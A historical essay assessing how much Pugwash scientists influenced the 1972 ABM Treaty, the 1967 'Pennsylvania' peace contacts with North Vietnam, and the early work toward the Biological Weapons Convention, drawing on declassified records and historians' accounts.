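When Kosygin visited London in February 1967, the British foreign secretary, George Brown, asked him to consider a mutual halt to ABM development. According to the US State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967), which an American official compiled from the British record, Kosygin asked what kind of philosophy "concerned itself with killing people in the cheapest possible way". He said he fully understood that one side's defences would lead the other to build more offensive weapons, that ABMs were very costly, and that he did not want to develop them. But he thought that perfect defences in every country would neutralise nuclear war, and that governments would spend any money saved on ABMs on offensive missiles.

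Kosygin could thus explain the American argument about the arms race and still reject it. In the notes he does not mention crisis stability.

That June Kosygin met President Johnson at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey. On the first morning he told Johnson that offensive weapons caused much more tension than ABMs did. Over lunch the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained to him why missile defences were destabilising. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" by the explanation. According to *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)*, a digest of the talks, Kosygin was willing to consider limits if they covered both kinds of weapon, and Johnson and McNamara told him they meant both. Two days later he complained again that they wanted to limit only defences, and he doubted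 that talks could achieve much while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

In August an American official wrote to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, about a conversation in Moscow with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin (National Security Archive, 1967). The official reported that the Soviet government had apparently debated ABMs at length. Dobrynin said that diplomats struggled in the debate because opponents of an agreement, whom the official took to be the military, could raise technical points that a diplomat could not dispute. A physicist or an engineer could dispute them, so the Soviet Pugwashites could plausibly have had influence here. They could have told the leaders that a general's technical claims were wrong without having to persuade anyone to accept a theory of deterrence.

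Some Soviet officials heard the scientists' arguments directly at the SADS meeting in December. Political leaders also noticed the disagreement about ABMs within the Soviet delegation at another conference that year.

The talks Johnson wanted took two more years to begin. The US State Department attributes the delay first to Soviet leaders, who linked arms control to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, just before the two governments were to announce formal talks, Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia. In November Richard Nixon, who had his own plans for dealing with Moscow, won the US presidential election. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

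In *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, Burr (2001) follows the negotiations through declassified American records. In the first round the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, expressed concern that ABMs were destabilising. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, still thought Moscow would insist on keeping a limited system. In April 1970 the Americans offered an agreement under which each side could defend only its capital, and Nixon and Kissinger may well have expected a refusal. But the Soviet delegates were interested, and in August they strongly reaffirmed their choice of a capital-only defence. This was awkward for Nixon, who was asking Congress to pay for ABM sites at missile bases in North Dakota and Montana. In March 1971 his delegation proposed that the United States have four sites and the Soviet Union one, which the Soviet delegates thought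 absurd.

On 30 November 1971 Aleksandr Shchukin, by then a Soviet negotiator, proposed that the treaty ban any defence of a country's whole territory. In the mid-1960s he had mocked the idea of forbidding defence, and in 1967 he had debated ABMs with the Americans at the SADS meeting. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, saw the proposal as evidence that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence. A few days earlier, Smith's delegation had suggested that the Soviet side might instead be offering a broad ban to counter American proposals for specific limits on radars and future weapons.

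Shchukin is the most visible personal link between the private meetings and the treaty's text. But in 1971 he was speaking for his government, and the negotiating record does not show whether or when his own opinion changed.

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972, along with an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. These were the treaty's main terms:

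- Each country could have two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither could build an ABM defence of its whole territory.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards.
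- Each country would monitor the other with satellites and its other national equipment, and a joint commission would deal with disputes.
- The treaty had no end date, but either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests.

In 1974 the two governments cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed.

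### The case for the scientists

Evangelista makes the fullest case that the scientists influenced this decision. He argues that transnational groups encouraged moderate Soviet policies over hard-line ones by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. The Soviet Pugwashites had personal and institutional connections to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the officials responsible for arms control. Some of their superiors in the Academy of Sciences were close to the Soviet leaders, who respected them greatly. A KGB agent who attended the meetings could also have reported on them.

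There is much less evidence that anybody used these connections to argue against ABMs. The president of the Academy argued for deterrence at an important meeting, but that meeting was about offensive forces. Historians know little about any of the advice Soviet leaders received on arms control, so this lack of evidence does not count heavily against Evangelista.

He also points out that Soviet leaders came to understand the stability argument while the scientists were making it, and that the government later used it in public and in private talks with the Americans. The private statements are more persuasive than the public ones, but the Soviet delegates were still speaking to Americans and could have adopted American vocabulary to show that they were ready to bargain. Kosygin's conversation in London also weakens the inference, because he could repeat the arms-race argument well at a time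 when he rejected it. A record of the leaders using the argument among themselves would be far better evidence.

The Soviet scientists' own claims need similar caution. Evangelista and colleagues note that Millionshchikov's report of September 1972, which credited Pugwash with the treaty, was an attempt to justify continued government support. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, knows of no independent proof of his claims about most of the agreements he listed. She thinks there is "abundant evidence" in the case of the ABM Treaty, but she does not present it. Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World*, wrote that Soviet scientists persuaded the leadership to downplay missile defence during the 1970s and 1980s. He was one of those scientists, and most of that period came after the treaty.

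One way around the problem of self-serving statements is to look at what the Soviet government built. In his Russian dissertation, *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг*, Podvig (2004) argues that declared policy very rarely reflected what Soviet leaders and institutions thought about security, and that their weapons decisions are more reliable evidence. By that measure, Soviet leaders do not seem to have been won over by the scientists. They kept a defence around Moscow, their largest city, and had little interest in defending missile bases, roughly the reverse of what Murray Gell-Mann had recommended. When the Americans offered a complete ban on ABMs in August 1970, the Soviet government still preferred to defend capitals. Keeping a hundred interceptors was not very dangerous, since they could do little against the whole American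 force. But a government that had fully accepted the scientists' theory would have had good reason to agree to the ban.

### Other reasons to limit missile defences

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), construction of the Moscow system slowed in 1968, and only 64 of the planned 128 interceptors, at four of the eight planned complexes, were complete by 1969–70. The slowdown began more than a year before SALT opened. In a memorandum of August 1970, which Burr reproduces, CIA analysts were guessing about the motive, but they thought the Soviet government had probably recognised that a determined attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its supply of interceptors.

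Soviet engineers could have discovered these weaknesses without American help. But by 1968 the scientists had been discussing ABMs with their American colleagues for four years, so the slowdown does not prove that the talks came too late to matter. The failure of one system also does not explain why a government would give up better ones in the future. In December 1971 Shchukin asked the Americans why a treaty should prohibit new technology that could do the same job more efficiently and cheaply, so at least some people on the Soviet side evidently still had hopes for missile defence.

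Kosygin worried about money. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Johnson at Glassboro that he was preparing a three-year budget and struggled to explain to Soviet agencies why he could not grant all their requests. But he already knew in 1967 that ABMs were expensive, and he still refused to limit them on their own. Cost was a constant reason to want limits, so it does not easily explain why the Soviet position changed between 1967 and 1970, unless the poor progress of the Moscow system had made the expense look worse.

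The leaders also wanted an arms control agreement for its own sake. In a note to *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler, whose theory gives American experts the central role, says that Soviet leaders hoped to strengthen détente, establish their formal equality with the United States and move money to the civilian economy, and that they knew the Americans had a technological lead. Evangelista agrees that the desire for some success in arms control was an important reason for accepting limits on ABMs. ABMs were an available subject for an agreement because American officials had been proposing limits on them since 1964. When the talks on a comprehensive agreement stalled in late 1970, Moscow turned to ABMs as the easier subject.

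Soviet fear of the American programme may be the strongest rival explanation. In 1969 Nixon announced Safeguard, a planned system of 12 ABM sites, and he and Kissinger used it as a bargaining chip. That August the Senate tied over its funding, which survived only because Vice President Spiro Agnew cast the deciding vote. Soviet negotiators worried about Safeguard, and a treaty limiting each side to defending its capital would have stopped the Americans from building the sites they wanted. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) likewise attributes much of Moscow's interest in SALT to a wish to keep ABMs from worsening the offensive arms race.

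This explanation holds even if the scientists had little influence. Any government can see that it would be better off if its opponent had no defences. The American scientists made the more unusual argument that a country's own defences could make it less safe, but Soviet leaders could give up most of theirs to stop Safeguard without believing that.

Safeguard was less of a threat than it looked. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides told him that four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence if the Soviet threat grew as large as they feared. Kissinger later admitted privately that he had no military rationale for the sites. Soviet leaders did not have these papers, but they could follow the opposition in Congress, so they may have suspected that Congress would end Safeguard if they waited.

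American officials had also been making the scientists' argument to Soviet officials directly. Dobrynin thought it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak to Kosygin in front of so many people at Glassboro, and said he had found his private talk with McNamara much more convincing. This shows that an official could make the case persuasively, at least to an ambassador.

The officials and the scientists are hard to treat as separate influences, though. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists Jerome Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky among those present when Johnson discussed ABMs with his advisers. Both also discussed limits on ABMs privately with Soviet contacts. If American scientists helped persuade McNamara and McNamara helped persuade Moscow, then scientists influenced the treaty, but they could have done so without Pugwash or SADS.

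Kissinger and Dobrynin's back channel affected the form of the agreement more than the Soviet view of ABMs. From January 1971 they worked out a deal to negotiate a separate ABM agreement alongside a freeze on offensive weapons, and Nixon announced the deal on 20 May. By then the Soviet delegates had favoured capital-only defences for about a year, but Kissinger refused to treat capital-only defences as settled.

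Burr gives the two delegations most of the credit for the text of the treaty, which they negotiated article by article. In April 1972 the delegations went skiing together in Lapland. On the flight back to Helsinki, the American Raymond Garthoff and two Soviet officials, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov, discussed a compromise on the number of sites. Soon afterwards Brezhnev read very similar terms to Kissinger in Moscow, describing them as a response to an American proposal. The conversation on the flight was informal and clearly affected the treaty, but all three men were government officials.

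Evangelista finds that none of the other motives was decisive by itself. That is probably right, but a disappointing ABM system, an American programme worth stopping and a strong wish for an agreement could together have been enough without the scientists.

### A test of the argument

A 2022 case study, written for philanthropists who might fund Track II talks, breaks the argument that Pugwash influenced the treaty into six claims and rates the evidence for each.

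| Claim about the talks | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Participants developed new policy ideas | None |
| Participants changed their policy preferences | Strong |
| They would not otherwise have changed them | Weak |
| They passed ideas to their governments and so changed policy | Weak |
| The talks let the two sides share information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships |
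| Participants advanced solutions that both sides could accept | Weak |

The Americans had worked out their case against ABMs before the meetings, which explains the first rating. The "strong" rating for changed preferences seems generous. It depends mainly on accounts that Millionshchikov changed his mind in 1964, but in December 1967 he was still telling the Americans that they were the ones who had changed their position.

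The author considers two accounts of the Soviet decision about equally likely. All the leaders' technical advisers may have lost faith in ABMs by the time of SALT. The leaders would then have given up almost nothing by agreeing to limits, and would have agreed whether or not they believed the stability argument. Or, as Evangelista thinks, some misguided optimism about ABMs remained, in which case the leaders needed another reason to give up a weapon that might work, and the scientists' warnings about stability gave them one.

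The second half of that reasoning gives too little basis for crediting the scientists with the effect of their argument. If optimism survived, the stability argument may well have mattered, but Soviet leaders could have learned it from McNamara or the American negotiators. They could also have traded a promising weapon for an end to Safeguard. The chance that Pugwash made the difference is therefore lower than the chance that optimism survived.

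The author nevertheless called the treaty a big win for Track II talks. A reader objected that this did not fit the weak ratings or the even odds, since if the leaders already leaned towards limits, the scientists had only made a likely decision somewhat more likely. The reader also asked for probabilities. As a hypothetical example, if the scientists made no difference in the case where the advisers had lost faith, but otherwise raised the chance of Soviet agreement from 50 to 80 per cent, then even odds between the two accounts would mean they raised the overall chance by 15 percentage points. That could easily justify the cost of some conferences, but it is much less than causing the treaty. The author told another reader that Pugwash had probably not been necessary, because bargaining might have led Moscow to accept an American proposal anyway, but still considered its contribution very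 significant.

That other reader, who was writing a doctorate on arms control agreements, worried that the author had chosen Pugwash because it appeared to have succeeded. The author answered that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at best, which matters if a few great successes account for most of their value. This is a sensible reason to study an unusual case, but the treaty can show this only if the talks helped to produce it, which is disputed.

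### Which links hold, and whether the treaty reduced the danger

The evidence for contact is excellent, and there is fairly good evidence that some Soviet scientists came to take the American argument seriously. They had access to the Soviet leaders, although historians cannot say what advice they gave about ABMs. Soviet policy clearly changed between 1967 and 1970, but the scientists' influence on that change is harder to establish because the leaders had several other reasons for it. Dobrynin's complaint about technical arguments suggests a modest role, which fits the evidence. Scientists may have helped supporters of an agreement answer the military, and so made the decision easier or earlier.

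Even if the scientists did change the Soviet decision, the benefit depends on what the treaty achieved. Its preamble, reprinted in Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012), called limits on ABMs a substantial factor in curbing the offensive arms race, and Kissinger told members of Congress the same thing in June 1972. But the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing rapidly, and it is hard to believe that it would have grown much faster without the treaty. Neither country was about to build a defence against a full-scale attack by the other. The treaty also did not end the military competition over the defences it allowed. Unredacted reports that American war plans still included massive opening strikes on the Soviet ABM system after 1972, because the defence of Moscow remained.

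The treaty had more effect on the politics of arms control. The 1972 agreements were the first in which the two countries limited their strategic weapons, and they helped to improve relations and prepare for later negotiations. In the 1980s the treaty became an obstacle to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences based partly in space. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig 2000) describes how the Reagan administration claimed in 1985 that the treaty permitted the testing of new kinds of ABM. The stricter reading eventually prevailed, mostly because the US Senate defended its authority over treaties.

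The ABM Treaty also caused problems. Each side accused the other of violating it, and until September 1987 the Soviet Union delayed talks on reducing offensive weapons by tying them to the treaty's future. When the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty in 1991, it stated that the reductions would be viable only if both sides continued to observe the ABM Treaty.

Moscow's support for the ban had limits. In October 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss limited defences that would have violated it, and three months later the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, proposed a joint global defence with the United States. Relations with Washington had improved so much that an American defence seemed less threatening. The treaty probably lowered the risk of war a little during the Cold War, mainly by helping the two governments negotiate. It remained in force until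 the United States withdrew in June 2002.

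## Diplomatic cables on the 1967 Vietnam peace contacts

A Pugwash meeting in June 1967 led to a contact that carried messages between the United States and North Vietnam until October. A very full record of it survives, whereas nobody has found a record of what Mikhail Millionshchikov told the Soviet leaders about missile defence. American officials code-named the contact Pennsylvania and logged the conversations in cables and telephone notes. Much of this material is in *Settlement of the Conflict*, a formerly top-secret part of the Pentagon Papers, the US Defense Department's internal history of the war. Most of the North Vietnamese files are still closed.

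The United States and North Vietnam had no diplomatic relations and could not agree on how to begin talks. North Vietnam wanted the United States to stop bombing its territory first, without conditions. The Johnson administration would stop only if North Vietnam also showed some military restraint, for example by sending fewer men and supplies to South Vietnam.

### From Paris to Hanoi

Early in June a small group of Pugwash participants from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Paris to discuss Vietnam and the Middle East. The Americans were Henry Kissinger, Paul Doty and Bernard Feld. Kissinger and Herbert Marcovitch, a biologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, agreed that Marcovitch should go to Hanoi to find out what the North Vietnamese thought about negotiations. The Soviet participant endorsed the plan. Chester Cooper, a State Department official, described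 the meeting in a memo of 2 August.

Marcovitch took along Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance who worked for the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, had stayed in Aubrac's home in 1946 while negotiating with France. President de Gaulle let the two men go on condition that they acted unofficially.

Kissinger was a Harvard professor who also consulted for the State Department. Hershberg (2024), in *International Peace Initiatives*, notes that Kissinger had already helped with attempts to reach Hanoi through Czechoslovakia and through Jean Sainteny, a former French colonial administrator.

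Marcovitch and Aubrac were in Hanoi from 21 to 26 July. The premier, Pham Van Dong, told them they had received visas because of Aubrac's reputation. Marcovitch presented a version of a formula the Pugwash group had discussed in Paris, describing it as a private idea. Under it, the United States would stop the bombing, and North Vietnam would give an assurance not to use the halt to send more supplies south. Dong would not bargain over supplies, but he said that talks could follow an unconditional halt and that he would accept a halt in practice, without an announcement from Washington.

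At a second meeting, Dong went further, saying that some American troops would have to stay until a political settlement was complete and that his government would not hurry the unification of the country. He also said that the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement fighting in the South, could stay away from the first talks as long as those talks did not concern South Vietnam.

Ho received Aubrac without Marcovitch. He remembered the names of Aubrac's three children, gave him a ring made from what he said was the 2,000th American plane shot down over Vietnam, and left the details of negotiations to Dong. He also said that many people had tried to fool him.

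The two Frenchmen briefed Kissinger within hours of returning to Paris, using notes Aubrac had made during the meetings. They already disagreed about what Dong had meant. Aubrac thought a pause in the bombing could lead to an invitation to talk within days, while Marcovitch suspected that Hanoi might want a more formal assurance, even if it was secret.

### The August message

The historian Robert Brigham reports in *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam* that President Johnson called the contact "just another of those blind alleys" and that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, talked him into trying it. On 11 August Johnson approved a message for Kissinger to pass on. The United States would stop its air and naval bombardment of North Vietnam if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions". It would assume that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt during the talks.

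Kissinger told the Frenchmen on 17 August that "taking advantage" meant any increase in the movement of men and supplies into the South. This was a real concession, because it let North Vietnam keep supplying its forces at the existing rate. "Productive", he explained, meant that the Americans did not want talks to drag on during heavy fighting, as they had in Korea.

According to State Department records, Marcovitch and Aubrac objected to the word "if" because they found it too conditional alongside the demand not to take advantage. They suggested a phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that", and Washington accepted the change within a day.

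The bombing damaged the contact much more than the wording of the message did. Johnson's advisers had been pressing him to widen the bombing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967*, Clark Clifford and General Maxwell Taylor recommended on 5 August that the protected zones around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong be made smaller. Aircraft then struck Hanoi on 21, 22 and 23 August, as the Frenchmen were asking for visas to deliver the message in person. Hanoi refused the visas.

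American officials blamed the weather, which had delayed raids planned for earlier in the month. Brigham does not accept this as a full explanation, and his account suggests the bad timing was partly deliberate. He writes that Johnson approved an escalation on 18 August, a week after approving the message, and allowed one target because he thought he would not want to approve it once talks had begun.

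Kissinger had also told the Frenchmen that the bombing near Hanoi would ease for ten days from 24 August, to protect them during their visit and to show goodwill. They asked at once whether this was an ultimatum. He replied that the United States would hardly issue one while offering to stop the bombing altogether.

### Eight weeks of messages

On 25 August Marcovitch and Aubrac gave the text to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris. He thought it "clearly significant" and cabled it to Hanoi. The North Vietnamese government rejected the offer on 11 September. It said that the offer was conditional and that it amounted to an ultimatum because it came after the raids and with a threat to resume them.

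Washington had by then extended the restriction on bombing around Hanoi, and it soon dropped the time limit. Kissinger complained that Hanoi described bombing near the city as pressure and a pause there as an ultimatum. But American aircraft were still attacking elsewhere, including Haiphong, and Bo told Marcovitch that the Americans were offering peace while escalating the war.

Secrecy made this worse. Kissinger explained in September that very few officials knew about the exchange, so reversing earlier bombing decisions without exposing it was difficult. The Americans let the bombing continue to keep the channel secret.

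Bo never met Kissinger, though Marcovitch urged him to almost every time they spoke. On 25 September Bo suggested that a preliminary talk might be possible, and five days later he said that too much had happened since July.

Johnson made the offer public in a speech in San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, and it became known as the San Antonio formula. The next day Marcovitch and Aubrac asked Bo what conditions he saw in the August text. He pointed to the words "prompt" and "productive", and to "with the understanding that", the phrase they had proposed because it would sound less conditional. They then told him about the passage in Johnson's speech. Bo had not yet studied the speech, but he was glad they mentioned the passage, because French headlines had made the American position sound conditional.

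Those involved seem to have understood "productive" differently. Bo said in October that his government took it to mean that the Americans wanted to discuss their aims in South Vietnam. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, thought a communist would read it as a demand to settle the outcome in advance, and recommended dropping the word.

In early October Marcovitch tried to get Bo to agree to a written sequence of steps. His draft described a public North Vietnamese statement from January as a "solemn engagement" to talk once the bombing stopped. Two days later Bo denied having used those words, although Marcovitch had recorded them in his notes. Marcovitch told Bo that if they could misunderstand each other so badly, he could no longer be of any use. Bo insisted that Marcovitch was still useful, and they drafted another version late that night. On 8 October the Americans offered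 to tell North Vietnam in advance the exact date the bombing would end.

Hanoi replied on 17 October that it could not receive Kissinger or comment on American proposals while the United States pursued a policy of escalation. Marcovitch still met Kissinger at the airport on 20 October in what Kissinger called "advanced euphoria", because he had noticed a change of tense in the reply's last sentence. Kissinger told him that a government that wanted to negotiate could find a clearer way of saying so. That evening Aubrac telephoned Bo and asked for an urgent meeting. Bo said there was nothing new to say and no reason to talk again.

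### Was there a chance to lose?

Brigham thinks the August raids ended the talks and helped the hard-liners in Hanoi, who could then tell colleagues in the foreign ministry that the Americans were not serious. He believes a settlement before the Tet offensive, the communist attack on South Vietnam's cities in January 1968, would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

McNamara also came to think that both governments had missed opportunities, and he worked with Brigham and others on an oral history of the war, *Argument without End* (2000). In a 1996 interview, quoted in *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009), he spoke of "very delicate negotiations" that he could not discuss when he left office. He had reasons to think well of the contact, since he had championed it despite the president's scepticism and had lost faith in the bombing.

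Hershberg takes the opposite view of Pennsylvania, and thinks the North Vietnamese strung the Americans along while secretly preparing for Tet. He cites a captured document, leaked in mid-1967, in which the party leader Le Duan told fighters in the South not to depend on negotiations. Le Duan said the party advocated talks to show that it cared about peace. Le Duan had reason to sound tough to guerrillas, but Hanoi's conduct that autumn was consistent with what he said.

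The cables fit Hershberg's interpretation better. Dong's remarks in July were the best evidence that Hanoi was willing to talk, and Marcovitch and Aubrac repeatedly asked Bo to confirm them. Bo noticed that the remarks differed from his government's public position and promised to check. By 9 October he could offer only a French saying that whoever does not say no agrees. During the eight weeks that the American offer stayed open, the North Vietnamese made no counterproposal beyond repeating that the bombing must end first.

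Brigham's account of August also does not fully match the documents. He says the raids fell on the day the two men were due to leave for Hanoi, but they had no visas. The raids may have been the reason the visas were refused, as Bo said, or an excuse.

The Vietnamese evidence does not settle the matter. Luu Van Loi and Nguyen Anh Vu published a Vietnamese history of the secret contacts that draws on internal records, but Hershberg warns that it uses them selectively. The Politburo's records, which would show whether anyone there argued for accepting the August offer, remain closed. Hershberg's research in Polish and Vietnamese sources shows that Hanoi did not always refuse talks. In November 1966 it authorised Poland to arrange direct talks with the Americans in Warsaw, but the United States bombed the Hanoi area in December and the talks never took place. Hanoi's leaders therefore had some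 reason to see the raids of August 1967 as a repetition.

Even if the North Vietnamese had agreed to talk in September 1967, they might not have agreed to much else. The American and North Vietnamese governments began talks in 1968 but didn't reach a ceasefire until 1973. An earlier start might have saved lives, but Brigham's figure depends on a peace agreement, and nobody in the Pennsylvania exchanges negotiated one.

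### The San Antonio formula and the Paris talks

A more modest claim is that the Pennsylvania formula prepared the way for the talks that opened in Paris in May 1968. The Pentagon's historians followed both sides' terms closely, and the gap between them narrowed.

| Date | United States | North Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1967 | Would stop bombing only in return for military restraint | Talks "could" follow an unconditional halt |
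| August–September 1967 | Would stop if productive talks followed promptly, and assumed North Vietnam would not take advantage | Rejected the offer as conditional |
| October 1967 | Offered to give the date of the halt in advance | Would not comment during escalation |
| December 1967 | No new offer | Talks "will" follow an unconditional halt |
| February 1968 | Explained that normal supplies to the South could continue | Talks could start about three weeks after a halt, or sooner |
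| 31 March–3 April 1968 | Sharply limited the bombing | Agreed to direct contacts |

According to the historians, the American position stayed essentially the same from February 1967 until 25 August, when Marcovitch and Aubrac delivered the new terms. These accepted that the war in the South might continue at about the same rate during negotiations. Pennsylvania therefore contributed to a real change of policy, but how much is harder to say, because Johnson's officials had other information. In early June the North Vietnamese ambassador in Beijing had told his Norwegian colleague that Hanoi's only condition for talks was an end to the bombing, and the Norwegians had passed this on. The July visit added Dong's assurance that the halt could be unannounced and his hints about a settlement.

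The last row of the table is the main difficulty for the claim, because neither side followed the formula. Johnson cut the bombing without first getting an assurance of productive talks, and the North Vietnamese agreed to meet although he had not stopped the bombing completely. Hershberg attributes the breakthrough to military and political events. Tet had shaken American confidence, and Johnson, facing a strong challenge from antiwar Democrats, withdrew from the presidential race in the speech that announced the bombing cut. Hershberg thinks Pennsylvania contributed only slightly, by prompting the San Antonio speech.

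The Pentagon's historians wrote that both governments had treated the channel as a major one, but that it had accomplished little except to clarify what the Americans meant by "no advantage". Later American statements made the meaning unclear again. At least four other channels, through Romania, Sweden, Norway and Italy, were active between late 1967 and March 1968, and the terms kept changing in them after Bo stopped taking Aubrac's calls.

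### Pugwash or personal ties

*McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam*, a post on a blog about Pugwash's history, says that Pugwash provided the back channel. In the interview it quotes, McNamara said that Kissinger's visit to a Pugwash meeting had "oddly enough" triggered the negotiations. McNamara's version is closer to the documents. Pugwash brought Kissinger and Marcovitch together and gave them a chance to discuss a formula and get a Soviet colleague's approval. Without the June meeting, this mission would probably not have happened.

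After that, Pugwash connections mattered little. Aubrac's friendship with Ho gained access in Hanoi, and Cooper does not list Aubrac among those at the Paris meeting. In early September Marcovitch asked Bo if he would prefer to see someone less close to the American government, such as Feld. Bo said no and that he wanted authority to see Kissinger. A few days later Marcovitch offered to have Millionshchikov come to Paris and vouch for the mission, but Bo declined that too. He wanted someone who could speak for Washington, and a scientist's independence was no advantage to him.

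The Americans had also been looking for an intermediary with personal ties in Hanoi before Pugwash provided one. After the Warsaw talks fell through, they tried to send Sainteny, who described himself as the white man Hanoi trusted most, but de Gaulle vetoed the trip. If de Gaulle had allowed it, Sainteny might have carried much the same messages without a Pugwash meeting.

Marcovitch and Aubrac seem to have relayed messages well. The Pentagon's historians distrusted most of the go-betweens, who all wanted the bombing to stop, and considered the Romanians very poor reporters. They found no sign that the two Frenchmen's sympathies had distorted the messages, and praised Kissinger's handling of the exchange. They thought the most reliable intermediary was probably the Norwegian ambassador in Beijing, a career diplomat who took careful notes. On 25 September, Kissinger sent word to Bo through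 Marcovitch that intermediaries, however trustworthy, were no substitute for direct contact.

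## Study groups, government reviews and the ban on biological weapons

Herbert Marcovitch and Henry Kissinger, who planned the Vietnam contact together, also contributed separately to the ban on biological weapons. Marcovitch was one of a handful of scientists whose conversations in 1963 led Pugwash to try out laboratory inspections. Kissinger later ran the White House review after which the United States gave up its biological weapons in November 1969. That decision opened the way to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. British Pugwash credits the treaty to close cooperation between Pugwash, the World Health Organization (WHO) and Solly Zuckerman, without mentioning the American government.

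### The study group and its laboratory visits

The fullest account of Pugwash's work on the subject is Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). Perry Robinson, a British chemist who joined Pugwash in 1968, warned that any conclusions about its influence could only be tentative.

The work began in August 1959, when 26 people met at Cyrus Eaton's lodge. It was the first Cold War conference to bring together scientists from both blocs who understood chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet chemist Mikhail Dubinin said that about two milligrams of certain nerve agents on the skin could kill a person. Western governments still kept even the chemical identity of those agents secret, and the US Army did not publish its own estimate for about 20 years. In their final statement, the participants asked every country to join the Geneva Protocol of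 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. They also asked governments to end official secrecy in microbiology and related fields. Inspection seemed to them "incomparably more difficult" for these weapons than for nuclear ones.

Pugwash did little more until September 1963, when six people at a conference in Dubrovnik met on the beach to discuss biological weapons. They included Marcovitch; Alexander Rich, who had signed the black-box statement a year earlier; Martin Kaplan, an American microbiologist at the WHO; and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. Meselson had just visited the Paris office of the Western European Union, a defence alliance whose inspectors had been checking laboratories in its member countries since 1959. A small team examined production records and research trends. The six wanted to try similar inspections in a few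 countries from both blocs and from neutral Europe.

At Karlovy Vary in 1964 Pugwash set up a study group to prepare the trial. Kaplan led it, and his colleagues included Carl-Göran Hedén of Sweden, Ole Maaløe of Denmark, Ivan Málek of Czechoslovakia, John Humphrey of Britain and Meselson. That October Kaplan was already writing to Hedén about whom to invite (Kaplan 1964). Sixty-four people from 16 countries attended the group's seven meetings between 1964 and 1969, but its steering committee had no Soviet member until 1974. The group was probably a much weaker link to Moscow than SADS was.

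In October 1965 the group decided to leave chemical weapons aside because armies already relied on them, whereas biological weapons were less developed and a ban seemed achievable. The group also planned the trial visits, and an official of the Western European Union advised it on the questionnaire that each laboratory should fill in beforehand. In a letter to two American scientists, Kaplan (1990) recalled visits to two large commercial laboratories in France and Switzerland and, he believed, one in a Scandinavian country. He wrote that Pugwash gave up the effort as unfeasible.

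Pugwash had no money for this kind of research. Sweden was then founding the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), partly on Pugwash's advice. Once SIPRI was running in late 1966, it took over the trial visits and a second project on detecting microbes quickly. SIPRI traces its six-volume study of chemical and biological warfare to the Pugwash microbiologists. From late 1968, it gave draft chapters of the study to the diplomats discussing these weapons in Geneva.

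Treating biological weapons separately from chemical ones made the Convention possible, but SIPRI, which had taken over the Pugwash work, came to oppose this. It thought that a treaty leaving out chemical weapons would seem to condone them while the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, first in a working paper of 1968 and then in a draft of 1969. British ministers in touch with SIPRI had heard about the trial inspections by then, so the Pugwash work may have encouraged them.

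### Meselson's route to Kissinger

Meselson had come to the subject through the US government. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he said that Paul Doty got him a summer job at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1963. He visited Fort Detrick in Maryland, the Army's centre for biological weapons, where a colonel showed him a building for growing anthrax spores and said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best argument against biological weapons, because the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so it had nothing to gain from showing the world a cheap substitute.

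He spent the next six years looking for someone who could act on this. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), he encouraged a petition against future work on biological warfare, and more than 5,000 scientists signed it. The petition reached President Johnson's White House in 1967, when the Vietnam War made any criticism of American weapons awkward, and did not change the policy.

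Perry Robinson writes that Kissinger first encountered serious thinking about the control of biological weapons in May 1967 at Mariánské Lázně in Czechoslovakia, when Meselson introduced him to it. Kissinger was there for a Pugwash meeting on European security. Meselson also remembers driving him around at a Pugwash meeting in Europe. But the two men were already friends, worked in neighbouring buildings at Harvard and had attended the same monthly arms control seminar since 1966, so they probably did not need Pugwash to have this conversation.

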